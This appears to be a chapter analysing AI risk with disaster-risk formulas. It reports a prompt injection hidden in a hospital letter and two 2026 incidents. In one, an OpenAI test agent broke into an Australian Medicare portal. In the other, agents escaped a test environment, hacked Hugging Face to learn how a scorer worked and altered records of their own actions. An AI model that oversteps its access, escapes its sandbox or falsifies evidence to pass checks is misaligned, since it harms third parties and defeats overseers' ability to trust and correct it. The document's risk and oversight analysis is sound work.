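If a hospital uses AI to sort referral letters, an attacker could hide an instruction in a letter, in white text on a white background, telling the system to mark the patient as urgent. Engineers can make the system less vulnerable by training it on many such letters so that it learns to ignore the hidden instructions. Resistance to this kind of attack is called adversarial robustness.

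As with filters, a good score against known tricks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who keeps trying new ones. A fairer test uses attackers who know how the defence works and have time to adapt. The hospital can also have a nurse check every letter that the system marks as urgent, which limits the damage when a trick succeeds.

### Vaccines and protective equipment

If somebody used AI to help design a pathogen, vaccines and masks would protect people without any change to the model. If 70% of a town has received a vaccine that prevents 90% of illness in vaccinated people, 63% fewer people fall ill after the same contact with the pathogen. The benefit could be greater if vaccinated people also infect fewer others, though that extra benefit counts as lower exposure.

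A vaccine usually works against one disease or a few related ones, so it helps only if the attacker chooses a pathogen that somebody has prepared for. Good masks work against many airborne pathogens, including unknown ones, but only while people wear them, so masks stored in a warehouse protect nobody. From the first day of an outbreak, before anyone knows what the pathogen is, nurses need masks that fit them.

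### Teaching people to judge what they read

The persuasion experiments are discouraging for media literacy training that teaches people to spot lies as they read. Participants barely noticed false claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Labelling messages as AI-written may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

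Knowing the subject may help a little, since AI's lead was smaller among better-informed participants. Lessons about how vaccines or elections work might therefore do more than general warnings about AI. Rules that don't rely on anyone's judgement in the moment look more promising for protecting money. A finance director who must telephone the supplier on a known number before changing its bank details is protected even if she believes a fraudulent message. The experiments did not test such rules, so their advantage is only inferred.

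### Keeping human skills and manual fallbacks

A fallback lowers vulnerability only if people can still use it. Suppose the first hospital introduces software that calculates drug doses. After five years, many of its nurses have never worked out a dose by hand, and its paper charts are for drugs it no longer stocks. The hospital nominally still has a fallback, but its losses in an attack would be closer to those of the second hospital.

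Regular practice prevents this, but a ward that works without its computers for one shift every three months sees fewer patients on those days, and managers under pressure will be tempted to cancel the exercise. The gain is easy to overlook because it appears only when something fails. In the table of the two hospitals, paper charts save 800 treatments each time an attack gets in, so even a hospital that expects one successful attack every ten years could lose up to 80 treatments a year to practice without being worse off.

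Paper charts could also count as coping capacity, since staff use them after an attack has begun. It is simpler to count them under vulnerability if they determine how much care the hospital loses when its computers stop, and to count the work of restoring the computers as coping capacity. Either choice works as long as the analyst doesn't count the 800 saved treatments twice.

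## Coping capacity: response, recovery and the case where neither is possible

Vulnerability describes the conditions when harm begins, and coping capacity is what people can still do about it.

Suppose an attack shuts down a hospital's computers for five days. The hospital has no paper charts, so it cancels 200 treatments a day, or 1,000 in all. Paper charts would reduce the number of treatments cancelled each day, and a good repair team would shorten the shutdown.

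| | Cancelled per day | Days without computers | Total cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charts, slow repair | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Paper charts | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Fast repair | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Both | 40 | 2 | 80 |

Some measures affect both columns. If the hospital keeps a copy of its appointment list where attackers cannot reach it, clinics can open the next morning and technicians can rebuild the system sooner. Staff who know the network well reduce the damage from a break-in and speed up the repair. An analyst can enter such a measure in both columns, as long as each column counts only the effect that belongs there. Almost all coping capacity has to exist before anyone needs it, so the date of purchase doesn't determine where a measure belongs.

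### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, as part of an internal test, OpenAI asked an AI agent to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. The agent ended up inside a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

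Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The AI agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from another agency, then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, listed file names and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access.

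The dates below are Australian. The date the minister learned of the breach comes from Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
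| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 17 September | The responsible minister learns of it | 90 |
| 24 September | The government's announcement reaches the Australian public | 97 |

Many reports date the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when it happened. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days from the breach to the notification, but it uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. The gap was 83 days in either country's time. The same article dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, and a time zone difference could explain why the documents give a different date.

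### Detection

Nobody in the Australian government noticed the breach of its health portal, and government investigators set out to learn why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found the breach only through a review of records from billions of agent runs, which it began after a separate incident in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

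According to Engadget, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce identified earlier attempts by OpenAI agents to get into a University of New Mexico digital library on 25 and 26 May and a public data website on 28 May. Both attempts apparently failed, but they followed the same pattern, in which an agent could not get the data it was looking for and then searched for a security flaw. If OpenAI had recognised that pattern straight away, it would have had three weeks to change the tests before the Medicare breach.

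*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, found that detecting these incidents depends mainly on tests before release and on monitoring by developers. Independent evaluators check little of this work. Experts also disagree about which warning signs matter, and a model that anyone can download may run where nobody is monitoring it.

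The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale for ranking warning signs. At level 2, isolated incidents occur in systems already in use, or several research findings point to the same warning sign. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different uses. At level 4, incidents are widespread, there is evidence that systems are hiding what they do, and someone has been measurably harmed. At level 5, control mechanisms have failed and corrections no longer work.

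An alarm at level 5 would come too late for most responses, so the scale is useful mainly if people act on levels 2 and 3. Those levels emphasise incidents in systems already in use. The Medicare agent broke into a real server but was still in an internal test, so it is unclear how much the breach should raise the level.

### Notification

OpenAI knew about the breach for 29 days before it told Services Australia. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, but later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It emailed an address that Services Australia kept for security tips from the public and checked once a day, and the email went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after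 OpenAI sent the email.

During those months the agency couldn't repair a flaw it didn't know about, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the 83 days to about 57. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach, so a reporting deadline is of limited use without better detection.

Early notice also has a drawback, because early accounts are often wrong. Australia's deputy prime minister first described the agents' contact with three other government services as apparently "entirely normal", with only public information accessed, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had found an exposed access key linked to a Victorian health reporting system and retrieved information about how the system was set up. A reporting rule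 can deal with this by requiring a short first notice and regular corrections.

Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 already requires developers of the most advanced models to identify, respond to and report "critical safety incidents", including loss of control. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who disclose problems. Protecting employees matters because outsiders may otherwise have no way of knowing that a developer has an incident to report.

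On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into an OpenAI agent's breach of a government website. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), although CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to report immediately when their models "go rogue".

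### Containment

The Medicare breach needed little containment because the agent had apparently kept no access and the agency's staff could secure the server. A system that copied itself to other computers or resisted being switched off would be much harder to contain.

Suppose such a system starts on one computer and doubles the number it controls every day, and a response team can clear 1,000 computers at once. After nine days the system controls 512 computers, and the team can remove it completely. After fourteen days it controls more than 16,000, so a five-day delay in detection means the team can no longer contain it. In practice the spread would slow as the system ran out of poorly protected computers, but starting early would still help the team greatly.

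Somani and colleagues also argue, without giving numbers, that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They regard ordinary defences such as firewalls and malware detection as essential but possibly insufficient. They found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without one, a manager with incomplete evidence has to decide during the incident whether to shut down a profitable service, and may well wait for more evidence. Somani and colleagues want developers to set escalation procedures in advance and rehearse them regularly.

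System design can also give people more time to respond. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend "loose coupling", which means connecting components so that a failure in one does not quickly spread to the rest. If the hospital's drug orders go to its supplier once a day instead of instantly, staff have hours to catch a corrupted order, though patients may wait longer for an unusual drug.

Governments have begun to treat AI as a possible emergency. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government, defines preparedness as the ability to detect and prepare for urgent national security threats relating to AI. The study borrows from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also must prepare without knowing what will happen or when. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according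 to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Listing AI incidents gives officials a reason to plan for them, but it is weak evidence that they could contain one.

Exercises give somewhat better evidence. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario at RAND. Participants acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of the government's senior security officials, and had to recommend a response. An exercise like this can reveal that two departments each expect the other to act, but finding out whether engineers could shut down a particular data centre within an hour would need a practical test at the site.

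Incidents that cross borders are harder to handle because the company that can stop the AI system may be in a different country from the people it harms. Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests adapting existing international arrangements. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, could extend its crisis coordination to financial shocks involving AI, and a UN office could draw up protocols for cross-border incidents. International bodies can activate such protocols without waiting for states to agree. Even a short list of emergency contacts might have prevented the Medicare warning from being sent to a public mailbox.

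### Restoration and learning

Restoring the Medicare service was also comparatively easy, because the agent had apparently deleted nothing. The minister asked for the ageing portal's data to be moved to the government's better-protected data site. If the agent had copied patients' records, the agency could still have repaired the server, but it couldn't have made the records secret again. One incident can therefore cause both repairable and irreparable losses, and a single score for coping capacity would hide the difference.

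Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of economies that rely on AI agents, and that resilience should therefore be central to national AI strategy. If incidents do become frequent, quick recovery becomes more valuable. For a hospital that loses 200 treatments each day its computers are down, repairing them in two days instead of five prevents the loss of 600 treatments per attack. With ten attacks a year instead of one, that rises to 6,000 treatments a year, which makes the repair team much easier to justify.

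Learning from an incident can't reduce the loss it caused, so the benefit belongs in the next assessment, under whichever term it changes. OpenAI could make its agents less likely to look for flaws (hazard), and Services Australia could secure its other portals (vulnerability) or read its security mailbox more often (coping capacity). Other organisations can learn only from what the parties publish. Bot Mutiny reports that the Australian government released its review's recommendations but not its findings, and that much of the detailed timeline became public only after a senator asked for the documents.

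### Dividing by zero

All of these stages assume that somebody is able to respond. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider what happens if nobody is. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Risk is hazard × exposure × vulnerability, divided by the ability to cope.
2. If people lose control of a strong AI system, their ability to cope may be zero.
3. An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, so nobody can recover from it.
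4. The risk of such an event is therefore "limitlessly great".

The arithmetic doesn't support the conclusion, because dividing by a capacity of zero gives no answer. As capacity approaches zero, the result grows without bound, even though the possible loss is limited. In the river town, the expected loss cannot exceed 20 million a year, which is 1% of the 2 billion that the exposed houses are worth. Dividing the town's expected loss of 6 million by a capacity of 0.3 already gives that maximum. At a capacity of 0.01, the equation gives 600 million a year, thirty times the maximum.

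The equation also treats very different losses as equal. If a family loses its only photograph of a grandmother in a flood, it can't get the photograph back. The equation therefore counts the family's coping capacity as zero and the risk to the photograph as infinite, the same as the risk of human extinction.

An infinite risk would undermine Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to keep making systems more reliable. They calculate that, if a catastrophe is equally likely at any time, cutting its probability to a tenth makes civilisation last ten times longer on average. At a 1% chance a year, the average wait is about 100 years, and at 0.1% it is about 1,000. But if the risk were infinite before the cut, it would still be infinite afterwards, and the equation would show no benefit.

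### A version with a ceiling

A different formula avoids these problems:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability × (1 − *C*)

Here *C* is the share of the loss that people prevent or recover once harm has begun. It ranges from 0, when they can do nothing, to 1, when they can prevent or recover all of it. The table applies both formulas to the town, starting from the same 6 million.

| *C* | Divided by *C* | Multiplied by (1 − *C*) |
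|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 million | 0 |
| 0.5 | 12 million | 3 million |
| 0.1 | 60 million | 5.4 million |
| 0.01 | 600 million | 5.94 million |
| 0 | No value | 6 million |

On this scale, the 6 million in the division column is the loss when people cope as well as they can, while the 6 million in the multiplication column is the loss when nobody responds. An analyst who changes formulas therefore has to check whether the damage figures already reflect some coping. For example, if surveyors measured 30% damage after floods in which the fire brigade had rescued some of the furniture, multiplying by (1 − *C*) would count the brigade's work twice.

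Now suppose an AI catastrophe with a one in 1,000 chance each year would kill all 8 billion people alive. Nobody would be left to recover, so *C* is 0 and the last factor is 1. The expected loss is

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 × 1 × 1 = 8 million deaths a year.

This number is enormous but finite, and halving the chance of the catastrophe halves it. Hendrycks and Mazeika's practical lesson still holds. When *C* is fixed at zero, people can reduce the risk only by lowering the hazard, exposure or vulnerability before the catastrophe begins.

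### Permanence

Hendrycks and Mazeika could reply that they never meant the division literally, since they call their basic equation "notional". Their argument would then rest on the claim that existential risks "cannot be tolerated even once" because they threaten permanent failure, and that claim does not depend on the division.

This reply is much stronger. A catastrophe with a 1% chance each year of killing a tenth of humanity has the same expected toll as the extinction risk above, 8 million deaths a year. But it would leave 7.2 billion people alive to mourn, rebuild and take precautions, while extinction would leave nobody. An analyst who counted only expected deaths would rate the two risks as equal, and many people would think that a mistake.

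How large a mistake it is depends on one's ethical views. Somebody who thinks that only people already alive can be harmed may see little difference between the two, while somebody who also counts future generations will see a huge one. If humanity would otherwise have lasted another million years, at today's rate of about 130 million births a year, extinction would prevent 130 trillion lives. Others care most about the end of human culture, which is hard to count in lives. Neither formula gives a reason to prefer one of these views.

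Permanence also does not show that a risk is worth avoiding whatever the sacrifice. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that real systems can never reach zero risk. If "cannot be tolerated" ruled out every action with any chance of causing extinction, it might also rule out research that would lower the chance overall. It makes more sense to read the phrase as a demand to keep reducing the probability well past the point where engineers would normally stop.

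### When people can regain control

Extinction is permanent by definition, but loss of control may not be. Hendrycks and Mazeika write only that the ability to cope with it "may" be zero, and definitions of the term differ on whether it is reversible. Stix and colleagues found that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that loss of control is irreversible. The definition in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which does not rule out a difficult recovery that nobody had planned.

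Stix and colleagues therefore sort loss of control by how severe it is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, as the Medicare breach was after people learned of it. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Coping capacity can reduce the harm from the first two, but not from strict loss of control.

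Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible". He objects that the literature concentrates almost entirely on prevention. For the impossible cases, he recommends investing immediately in resilience to restrict what an AI system could attack. He calls this resilience, but in the disaster formula it mostly reduces exposure and vulnerability, because it has to be in place before control is lost.

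Better responses to recoverable incidents can make a permanent catastrophe less likely. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a serious loss-of-control incident, and responders regain control in 90% of cases. The chance of a permanent loss is then 0.1% a year. If training and faster detection raise the success rate to 95%, that chance falls to 0.05%, the same improvement as halving the number of incidents. But the success rate would be hard to estimate, because most of the evidence would come from weaker systems and milder incidents, and the systems most capable of causing a catastrophe are probably the hardest to bring back under control.

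## What multiplying the terms assumes, and where AI breaks the assumptions

Dividing by a coping capacity of zero gives an obviously meaningless result. Multiplying the other terms can also give wrong results, which are harder to notice because they look reasonable.

### What a product implies

If risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, it is zero whenever any term is zero. This is correct for a flood plain with no houses, but not when the zero comes from rounding. A failure with a 1 in 100,000 annual chance and a cost of 100 billion has an expected cost of 1 million a year, but an analyst who rounds the chance to 0.00% will calculate an expected cost of zero.

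Multiplying the terms also implies that cutting any one of them by the same percentage reduces risk by the same amount, as with the river town's dam, zoning and raised floors. That holds only if changing one term doesn't change the others. Hospitals that see fewer attacks might put off software updates, making them more vulnerable and undoing some of the gain.

Analysts usually multiply averages, such as the average number of attacks on an organisation and the average chance that an attack succeeds. For any two quantities *X* and *Y*, the correct answer is

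average of (*X* × *Y*) = (average of *X*) × (average of *Y*) + covariance of *X* and *Y*

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It is zero if they are uncorrelated, and multiplying their averages gives the right result. It is positive if the organisations that attract the most attacks are also the easiest to break into, and multiplying the averages gives too low a figure. With three terms, multiplying the averages is safe if the terms are fully independent, meaning that knowing some of them gives no information about the others.

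### Attacks on a thousand organisations

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 organisations have not installed a security update. An attack succeeds 50% of the time on these and 2% of the time on the rest, so the average chance of success is

0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.068, or 6.8%.

Criminals who attack 100 organisations chosen at random can expect 6.8 breaches. If they first search for organisations without the update and attack 100 of those, they can expect 50. The number of attacks and the average vulnerability across all organisations are the same in both cases, so multiplying them gives 6.8 both times, which is too low by a factor of more than seven in the second case.

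Targeting also changes which defences are worth buying.

| Measure | Average chance of success | Breaches, random targets | Breaches, unpatched organisations first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 6.8 | 50 |
| Halve the number of attacks | 6.8% | 3.4 | 25 |
| Make the 900 updated organisations impregnable | 5.0% | 5.0 | 50 |
| Update 50 of the other 100 | 4.4% | 4.4 | 26 |
| Update all 100 | 2.0% | 2.0 | 2 |

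Making the 900 updated organisations impossible to breach cuts average vulnerability by about a quarter, but it prevents no breaches if criminals attack only the other 100.

Targeting can also make the risk lower than an estimate based on averages. Criminals who want the largest ransoms might prefer big companies, which tend to have better security. If all 100 attacks hit updated organisations, only two should succeed.

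The terms can be correlated even when nobody is choosing targets. An AI system that reads medical scans might make most of its mistakes on rare diseases, because its training data included few examples of them, and patients with those diseases might also suffer most from a late diagnosis.

### Multiplying ratings from 1 to 5

When analysts have no probabilities or sums of money to multiply, they often ask experts to rate each term from 1 to 5, then multiply the ratings. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains why this doesn't work. Such a scale is ordinal, like the vulnerability ratings in the survey of 272 experts, which means it ranks things without measuring the distance between them.

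Suppose experts rate one risk 5 for hazard and 1 for vulnerability, and another 3 and 2. The products are 5 and 6, so the second risk looks greater. Krisper also lists a numbering in which each level is double the one below, so the five levels become 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The first risk now scores 16 × 1 = 16 and the second 4 × 2 = 8. The order has reversed although the experts' opinions haven't changed, and an ordinal scale provides no reason to prefer either numbering.

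Krisper also gives an example with real quantities, in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating. The ten-pound spill would get a higher severity rating, so it would rank as the higher risk. But the leak with the smaller spills loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other.

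The standard uses a risk matrix, a table that turns a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction, perhaps less than 10%, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. If frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. AI hazards may well follow this pattern, since faulty chatbot answers are common and mostly harmless, while a catastrophe would be rare.

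Ratings still allow some comparisons. If one risk rates higher than another on every term, it is the greater risk whatever numbers are assigned to the ratings. But if one has the higher hazard and the other the higher vulnerability, we can't tell from the ratings alone which is greater.

### The Homeland Security formula

The US Department of Homeland Security used a similar product to decide which targets to protect from terrorists:

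Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Here threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. "Vulnerability" is narrower than in disaster science, because how badly people suffer after a successful attack counts as consequence.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. He also argued that the three numbers are subjective and ambiguous, and that analysts cannot simply add up the resulting risks for separate targets or use the scores to work out how best to divide a budget. If a city guards one station, for example, attackers may move to the next, so the first station's safety depends partly on what happens at the second. Cox preferred models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response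 to each possible defence before choosing one.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a suitable way to break risk into parts. It rejected their product as "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because the terms usually depend on one another. But it rated the department's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes, which use the same product, as close to the state of the art. Those models draw on long records, and engineers have tested them against real disasters.

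The committee also found false precision. In a demonstration for part of Chicago, the department's index rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after hypothetical security improvements, which the department described as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The committee could not tell what had fallen by 31.06%. If each index could be wrong by 20%, the first might be 63 and the second 55, and security would have got worse. In another programme, the department's emergency agency, FEMA, set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant because it had no time to assess them all. Multiplying by 1 leaves the product unchanged, so vulnerability did not affect the decision.

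Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, described a problem beyond correlation. An attacker who learns the defender's ranking may avoid the attacks the defender most expects, so those attacks never happen. Another attacker might choose whatever the defender rates most likely to succeed, in which case even a random ranking would prove correct.

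Secrecy doesn't solve the problem if attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people, but the defender can reduce the toll to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. The attacker carries out whichever plan looks more likely to work. This table gives the expected deaths.

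| What the attacker can find out first | Defend only against B | Defend partly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The last row assumes that the attacker prefers plan A if both would work. A defender who relied only on the original percentages would predict plan B and defend against it alone, which is the better choice only if the attacker can learn nothing more. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the option whose worst plausible result is least bad. Here, that option is defending against both plans, which limits expected deaths to 144,000 but results in an extra 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker turns out to know no more than the defender.

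Ezell and colleagues defended the formula, arguing that expected consequences give a useful first indication of terrorism risk. Ezell later objected that the critics' toy examples did not prove that the critics' own methods would work at full scale, and said that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample does not show how often the formula misleads. Robust optimisation also needs somebody to decide which possibilities are plausible enough to include.

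Most of these objections apply to AI when someone uses it to attack. Criminals can use AI to search for weak targets, study their defences and move on when those defences improve. The objection about ambiguous terms applies at least as strongly, since writers on AI disagree about whether "vulnerability" belongs to a person or a machine. The argument about published rankings doesn't apply to ordinary malfunctions, such as a misplaced decimal point, because they don't occur in response to a risk assessment. A hospital can treat such errors much like faults in other equipment, provided it keeps records and checks whether the errors mainly affect certain patients.

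### A hazard that chooses its targets

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face does not fit neatly into either group, because no human attacker directed it and it was more than an ordinary malfunction. OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity problems, some of them possibly unsolvable. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended, but an automatic scorer might have rejected those answers. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident and identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

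These agents picked a target because of what it might contain, whereas a river floods whichever houses stand in its way. A list of exposed organisations drawn up before the test would probably have left out Hugging Face. The agents also reached several other services, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they broke into some of OpenAI's own internal systems. Exposure therefore grew during the event, by an amount that depended on the agents' skill (hazard) and on weaknesses in the systems around them (vulnerability). On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer and possible victim, whether the breach had affected its data. It found evidence that its own agents were responsible only three days later.

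The hazard also varied with the task. According to Forlini, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board came from the hardest 22%. OpenAI found the worst behaviour when agents had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time and computing power. An average over all tasks would hide this variation. If companies reserve their most persistent agents for their hardest problems and give those agents wide access, hazard and exposure will rise together.

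The agents also altered records of their own actions to get past the scorer. Developers use such records and test scores to estimate how dangerous a system is, so the agents interfered with the evidence about their own danger. This resembles the attacker Brown and Cox describe, who uses the defender's analysis, although nobody at OpenAI had set out to attack Hugging Face.

One incident is not enough to tell how often such incidents happen. But Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models broke into real systems during tests before release, so the problem is not limited to one company.

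The simplest fix is to use conditional terms, estimates that take the other terms into account. For the thousand organisations, the analyst replaces the average 6.8% with 50%, the chance of success against a target the criminals have chosen. The product is then 100 × 0.50 = 50, which is correct. For an AI test, the analyst would estimate the chance that agents leave their test environment, which systems they could then reach, and how likely each of those systems is to fail. The National Research Council accepts that conditional terms can be multiplied.

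This repair requires the analyst to know how the hazard selects its targets. Before July 2026, few people would have guessed that a scoring program would make Hugging Face an attractive target. Conditional estimates also go out of date when somebody acts on them. Once the 100 organisations install their updates, the criminals will look for a different weakness, and the old 50% will no longer apply. The committee warned that no simple product can represent these feedbacks. Modelling the attacker's responses, as Cox suggests, accounts for some of them, but the results depend on the assumptions about what the attacker wants. Nobody would have had much basis for such assumptions about agents whose goal was to fool a scorer.

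### Adoption that follows capability

People use a tool more when it gets better. Suppose an AI system makes one harmful mistake in every 10,000 tasks, and companies give it a million tasks a year, so it makes 100 harmful mistakes a year. If the developer halves the error rate, an analyst who holds exposure constant predicts 50. But because the new version is more reliable, companies give it 3 million tasks, and the number rises to 150. This resembles the levee effect, which the committee's breakdown of flood risk lists among the deeper uncertainties that analysts do not routinely address.

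Halving one term need not halve the loss, and in this example the total number of mistakes rose to 150. The improvement may still be good, because companies are also getting three times as much work done with half as many mistakes per task.

Long-term averages can mislead for the same reason. Suppose the damage from a typical attack and the number of organisations within reach both start at 1, on some scale, and rise to 3 the following year. Each averages 2, so multiplying the averages gives 4. But the yearly products are 1 and 9, which average 5. The faster both terms grow, the larger the error.

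Greater capability can also reduce exposure. A developer may restrict a model because it is dangerous, as OpenAI did with the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. A serious accident could also make companies disconnect systems they had been using.

The analyst can make the number of tasks depend on the system's reliability, or recalculate the risk whenever the system or its use changes. The first approach requires a forecast of how companies will behave, which may be harder to make than an estimate of the error rate. The second needs no such forecast, but its answer may be out of date within months. Such an answer may be enough for a hospital deciding whether to install this year's software, but it isn't enough for a government planning a power grid that will run for decades. Similarly, the National Research Council found existing natural-disaster models suitable for near-term decisions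 but wanted them to do more for long-term policy.

### AI as both attack and defence

As with the hospital's software updates, one new model can both raise the hazard and lower vulnerability. These effects might cancel out on average but not for the organisations most at risk.

Suppose AI lets the criminals attack 200 of the thousand organisations instead of 100. They still start with the unpatched ones. Before AI, they could expect 50 breaches.

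| Who uses AI for defence | Success rate on the 100 | Success rate on the 900 | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 2% | 52 |
| The 900 updated organisations | 50% | 1% | 51 |
| The 100 unpatched organisations, to install the update | 2% | 2% | 4 |

In the middle row, 90% of organisations have halved their vulnerability, but this prevents only one breach. In the last row, breaches fall by more than 90% from their level before AI, even though the criminals attack twice as often. The number of breaches depends most on whether the defensive tools reach the organisations that are behind, and those organisations may also have no one to run them.

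A longer chain of cause and effect can separate these influences better than a few broad terms. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that a risk model needs a scenario that sets out the steps from hazard to harm, and an estimate of how likely and how harmful those steps are. They treat an AI model's score on a capability test as only an input to that estimate, because the score leaves out who would misuse the model, against whom and how. They also warn against treating repeated attacks as independent, since criminals learn from their failures.

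*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks the risk of an attack into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of completing each stage, and the damage. It first estimates the risk from attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then estimate how much AI would change each part, using evidence such as a model's benchmark scores. The resulting increase in total risk is called the "uplift".

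*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) links the stages of an attack in a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which probabilities depend on others. Experts estimate the chance of success at each stage, assuming the attackers have completed the previous one.

Some invented figures show why this helps. Fifty criminal groups each make four attempts a year to break into a company, and 20% of attempts get in. Of all the attempts, 50% come from groups skilled enough to reach important files once inside. Multiplying the two percentages gives

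200 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 20 successful attacks.

But skilled groups are more likely to get in. If they account for 80% of the break-ins, the correct figure is 32 successful attacks. Suppose AI raises the share of attempts that get in from 20% to 30%. If the 80% stays the same, there are 48 successful attacks. But if the additional intruders are mostly beginners, the share who can reach the files might fall to 60%, which gives 36. The uplift is then 4 attacks a year instead of 16.

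This approach requires many estimates, and each depends on the structure of the scenario. An analyst who leaves out a route to harm will get an answer that looks complete but is too low. The cybersecurity model also multiplies expected success rates when one stage requires several techniques. Unless those rates are conditional, this again assumes that the techniques succeed or fail independently.

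The same model includes one case in which attackers have unrestricted access to the best current AI, and another in which their AI gets top scores on the chosen tests. Both cases change what the attackers have, but to learn whether AI makes companies safer overall, the analyst would also have to change what the defenders have, as in the table. That requires a comparison with a world without AI, and there will be less recent evidence of what that world would look like as more companies rely on AI.

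### No record of past catastrophes

Flood engineers often have 50 to 100 years of measurements from a river. The National Research Council warns that estimates of a thousand-year flood from so short a record are very uncertain, so engineers also look for traces of ancient floods in the landscape. The Council says that even in mature fields, estimates may be uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more.

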